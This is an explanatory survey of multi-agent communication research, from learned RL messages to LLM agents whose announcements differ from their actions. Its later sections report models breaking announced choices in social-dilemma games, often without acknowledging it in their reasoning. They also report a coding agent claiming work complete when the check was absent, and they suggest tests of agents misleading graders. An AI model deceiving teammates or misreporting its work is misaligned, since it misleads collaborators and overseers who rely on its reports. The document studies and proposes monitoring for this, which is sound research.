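Kim and colleagues tested the method in a hunting game, a navigation task and a traffic junction, with ten seeds each. It did better than the same training method without messages and better than four other ways of communicating. Its advantage was clearest in a hunt with four predators, in which two had to reach each prey together. There, the other ways of communicating did no better than sending no messages.

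The advantage could have come from planning ahead rather than from sharing the plan. To check this, Kim and colleagues gave agents their own imagined trajectories as an extra input but didn't let them send anything. Teams that shared their plans did better than these teams in both hunts tested this way.

"Intention" is a generous name for the content, though. These are the average weights in the hunt with three predators, where equal weighting would give every step 0.20:

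| | Now | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents see everything | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Agents see only nearby teammates | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both versions give the present about a third of the weight. The plan can also change as soon as the agent has sent it. In one plotted episode, two predators planned to move left, but one switched to prey near the center after the first exchange of messages. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* uses the term "message deceiving" for a mismatch between shared intentions and final decisions that arises when agents revise their plans simultaneously. The agents needn't be trying to mislead anyone. The paper proposes sending intentions only from leaders to followers.

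An observer can't read these messages directly because the numbers have no fixed meaning. The receiving networks learn along with the sender, so a high first number might go with moving left in one training run and with being close to prey in the next. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of learned communication, describes teams whose agents use words differently when sending than when receiving, which leaves separate codes that work only in specific combinations and conditions.

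The imagined trajectory is easier to interpret before compression, because it consists of predicted observations and actions in the game's own terms. Observers should log it at that stage. But it is a forecast based on guesses about teammates, and Kim and colleagues note that it is least accurate at the start of an episode, before any messages have arrived.

### When a message predicts the sender but nobody listens

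*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signaling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if a message it receives changes its behavior. One measure of signaling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

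Their experiment produced signaling without listening. Two agents played simple games in which each chose one of two, four or eight actions. The payoffs changed at random every round, both agents could see them, and both sent a message before acting. The messages were clearly related to the senders' next actions. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery, so that nothing an agent sent could possibly help:

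| Actions per agent | Speaker consistency, normal messages | Messages replaced before delivery | Separate networks for messages and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The relation between messages and actions persisted even though no message reached its recipient, because the agents used the same network layers to produce both. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the messages reflected that sorting too. With separate networks, most of the relation disappeared.

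To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues changed the message while holding the situation fixed, and computed how the listener's action probabilities changed. In 89% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games, the result was within 2% of the value expected if messages had no effect. The listeners barely needed the messages, since the payoffs alone predicted the other agent's action about as well.

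Weaker tests of whether agents use each other's messages can mislead. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures listening by predicting an agent's actions from the messages it received. That prediction can succeed even if the receiver ignores the messages, because both agents are reacting to the same situation. Switching the channel off can also mislead, because a network may fail on unfamiliar blank input even if the messages never contained anything useful.

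Evidence of signaling is enough to predict what the sender will do next, but showing that two agents coordinated by talking also requires evidence of listening.

### What language-model agents announce and what they do

An observer doesn't have to decode ordinary language, but an agent that writes "I will cooperate" may do something else. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six one-shot games. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. If all five order the cheap dish, each earns 3. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each. If all five switch, each earns 2.

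The experimenters told each model what it and the others had announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took an available gain 72.9% of the time when it didn't harm the group and 38.4% of the time when it did.

Another model then scored 20,428 of these departures for whether the agent's written reasoning acknowledged breaking its word. For most models, most departures scored low on this acknowledgment. Searching the reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would therefore have missed most of the departures. But the models had not chosen these announcements, and the prompt told them to maximize their payout, so the 56.6% doesn't measure how often agents break promises they choose to make.

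A follow-up had agents write their own. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five agents in a group for ten rounds of the same six games. Each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. In groups of identical models, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
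| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the least effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, when splitting a bill |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2%, when overfishing ruins a lake | 98.6%, when a bar is fun only if under half attend |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.0%, when the least effort sets everyone's reward | 61.9%, when someone must volunteer |

In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the breaks were already in the private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where its plans contained only 4.5% of the breaks. The one-shot study may have found low awareness because it asked agents for something different. The follow-up's prompt asked agents separately what they planned to do and what they would announce, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ. It also showed each agent its own plan again just before the final choice, which makes the plan and action more likely to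 agree. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action. METR's reading of agents' motives has the same problem.

An agent can break its announcement without being selfish. In the bill-splitting game, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. This earned them 2.99 each. Accurate announcements also don't guarantee cooperation. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models at first announced "cheap" and ordered "expensive". By the fourth round they were announcing "expensive" and ordering it, and their payoffs had not changed.

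Mixed groups also show which agents acted on the announcements. A lone Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the majority announced it, but the majority then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent earned 0.82 a round among GPT agents, who earned 2.37, and 0.02 among Claude agents, who earned 2.62.

These games reward agents for misleading each other, but a shared team reward doesn't. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of a program and could message its partner freely. The pair succeeded only if the merged program passed the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs.

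Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 32% of them, an agent had not done what it promised. One agent announced that it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported the work complete, but the merged program didn't contain the check. In another 42%, an agent had explained its plan clearly and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. *CollabSim* (2026) questioned agents during four collaborative tasks and found a similar weakness. In three of the tasks, the agents agreed least about what their partner intended.

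### What announcing costs the team

CooperBench also compared pairs that could send messages with pairs that couldn't. Agents used as much as 20% of their steps to communicate. Communication reduced conflicts between their edits but made no significant difference to their success. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of attempts that opened with a plan and 51.5% of those that didn't. Knowing where a partner will edit evidently doesn't ensure that the two pieces of code will work together.

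Messages can also make coordination worse. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), agents that talked while exploring succeeded less often. They also agreed less about their surroundings than they would have after exploring silently, by 0.05 to 0.15 on a measure of overlap. Counted alone, message content grounded in the surroundings increased agreement by 0.06 to 0.19, so false content canceled the benefit. When messages were free, agents sent more of them, but their success rate did not recover.

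Having agents report to an outside observer adds message traffic. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes 11 agents running a simulated evacuation. In a 15-minute run, the team needed only about 100 messages for its own work. Regular status reports would have taken about 50,000 messages, and reporting the start and end of every plan about 2,000. The paper's system inferred the team's state from the team's own messages about as well as human experts did, but it assumes that agents are truthful with their teammates.

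### A routine for checking announcements

Anyone who wants to explain a team by what its agents announce can check the announcements in five steps.

1. **Log each announcement before the action.** Record it in a form that later behavior can contradict: who will do what, where and by when. The agent's own vocabulary isn't a safe guide. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a Claude agent described an outcome as cooperation when both players had chosen the option that counted as defection.

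2. **Score it against what the agent then does.** Keep broken announcements apart from ones the agent openly revised and from ones it could never have carried out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies the last kind, such as a promise to act later by an agent that won't be running when the time comes. If an AI judge does the scoring, people should check a sample. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), all three AI judges missed misaligned emails that a human labeler had marked.

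3. **Compare with a guess from the situation alone.** Suppose the front Marine announces "advance" or "hold" 200 times and keeps to it 180 times. A model that sees only its position, health and the time step might be right 170 times, so 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The informative cases are those in which the two predictions differ. If there are 30 of them and the announcement is right in 20, it adds something, but not much.

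4. **Alter the message and watch the teammates.** Keep everything else the same and substitute a message that the agent might really have sent, not a blank one. For two coding agents, the experimenter could change "I'll edit lines 100 to 104" to "lines 200 to 204". A partner that is listening should avoid the new lines. As a control, the experimenter can reword the original message without changing its meaning, which should make no difference.

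5. **Test cases in which honesty is costly.** Shi and colleagues measure the temptation to break an announcement as the best payoff from breaking it minus the payoff from keeping it, assuming that everyone else keeps theirs. For a diner who has announced "cheap" along with four others, that is 6.8 − 3, or 3.8. Agents with a shared reward have no such reason to mislead a teammate, but they may have one to mislead whoever grades them. An experimenter could let a coder report that its feature works and then show it a failing test that nobody else will see. The results from costly cases belong beside those from easy ones, since the same model can keep its word in one game and break it in another.
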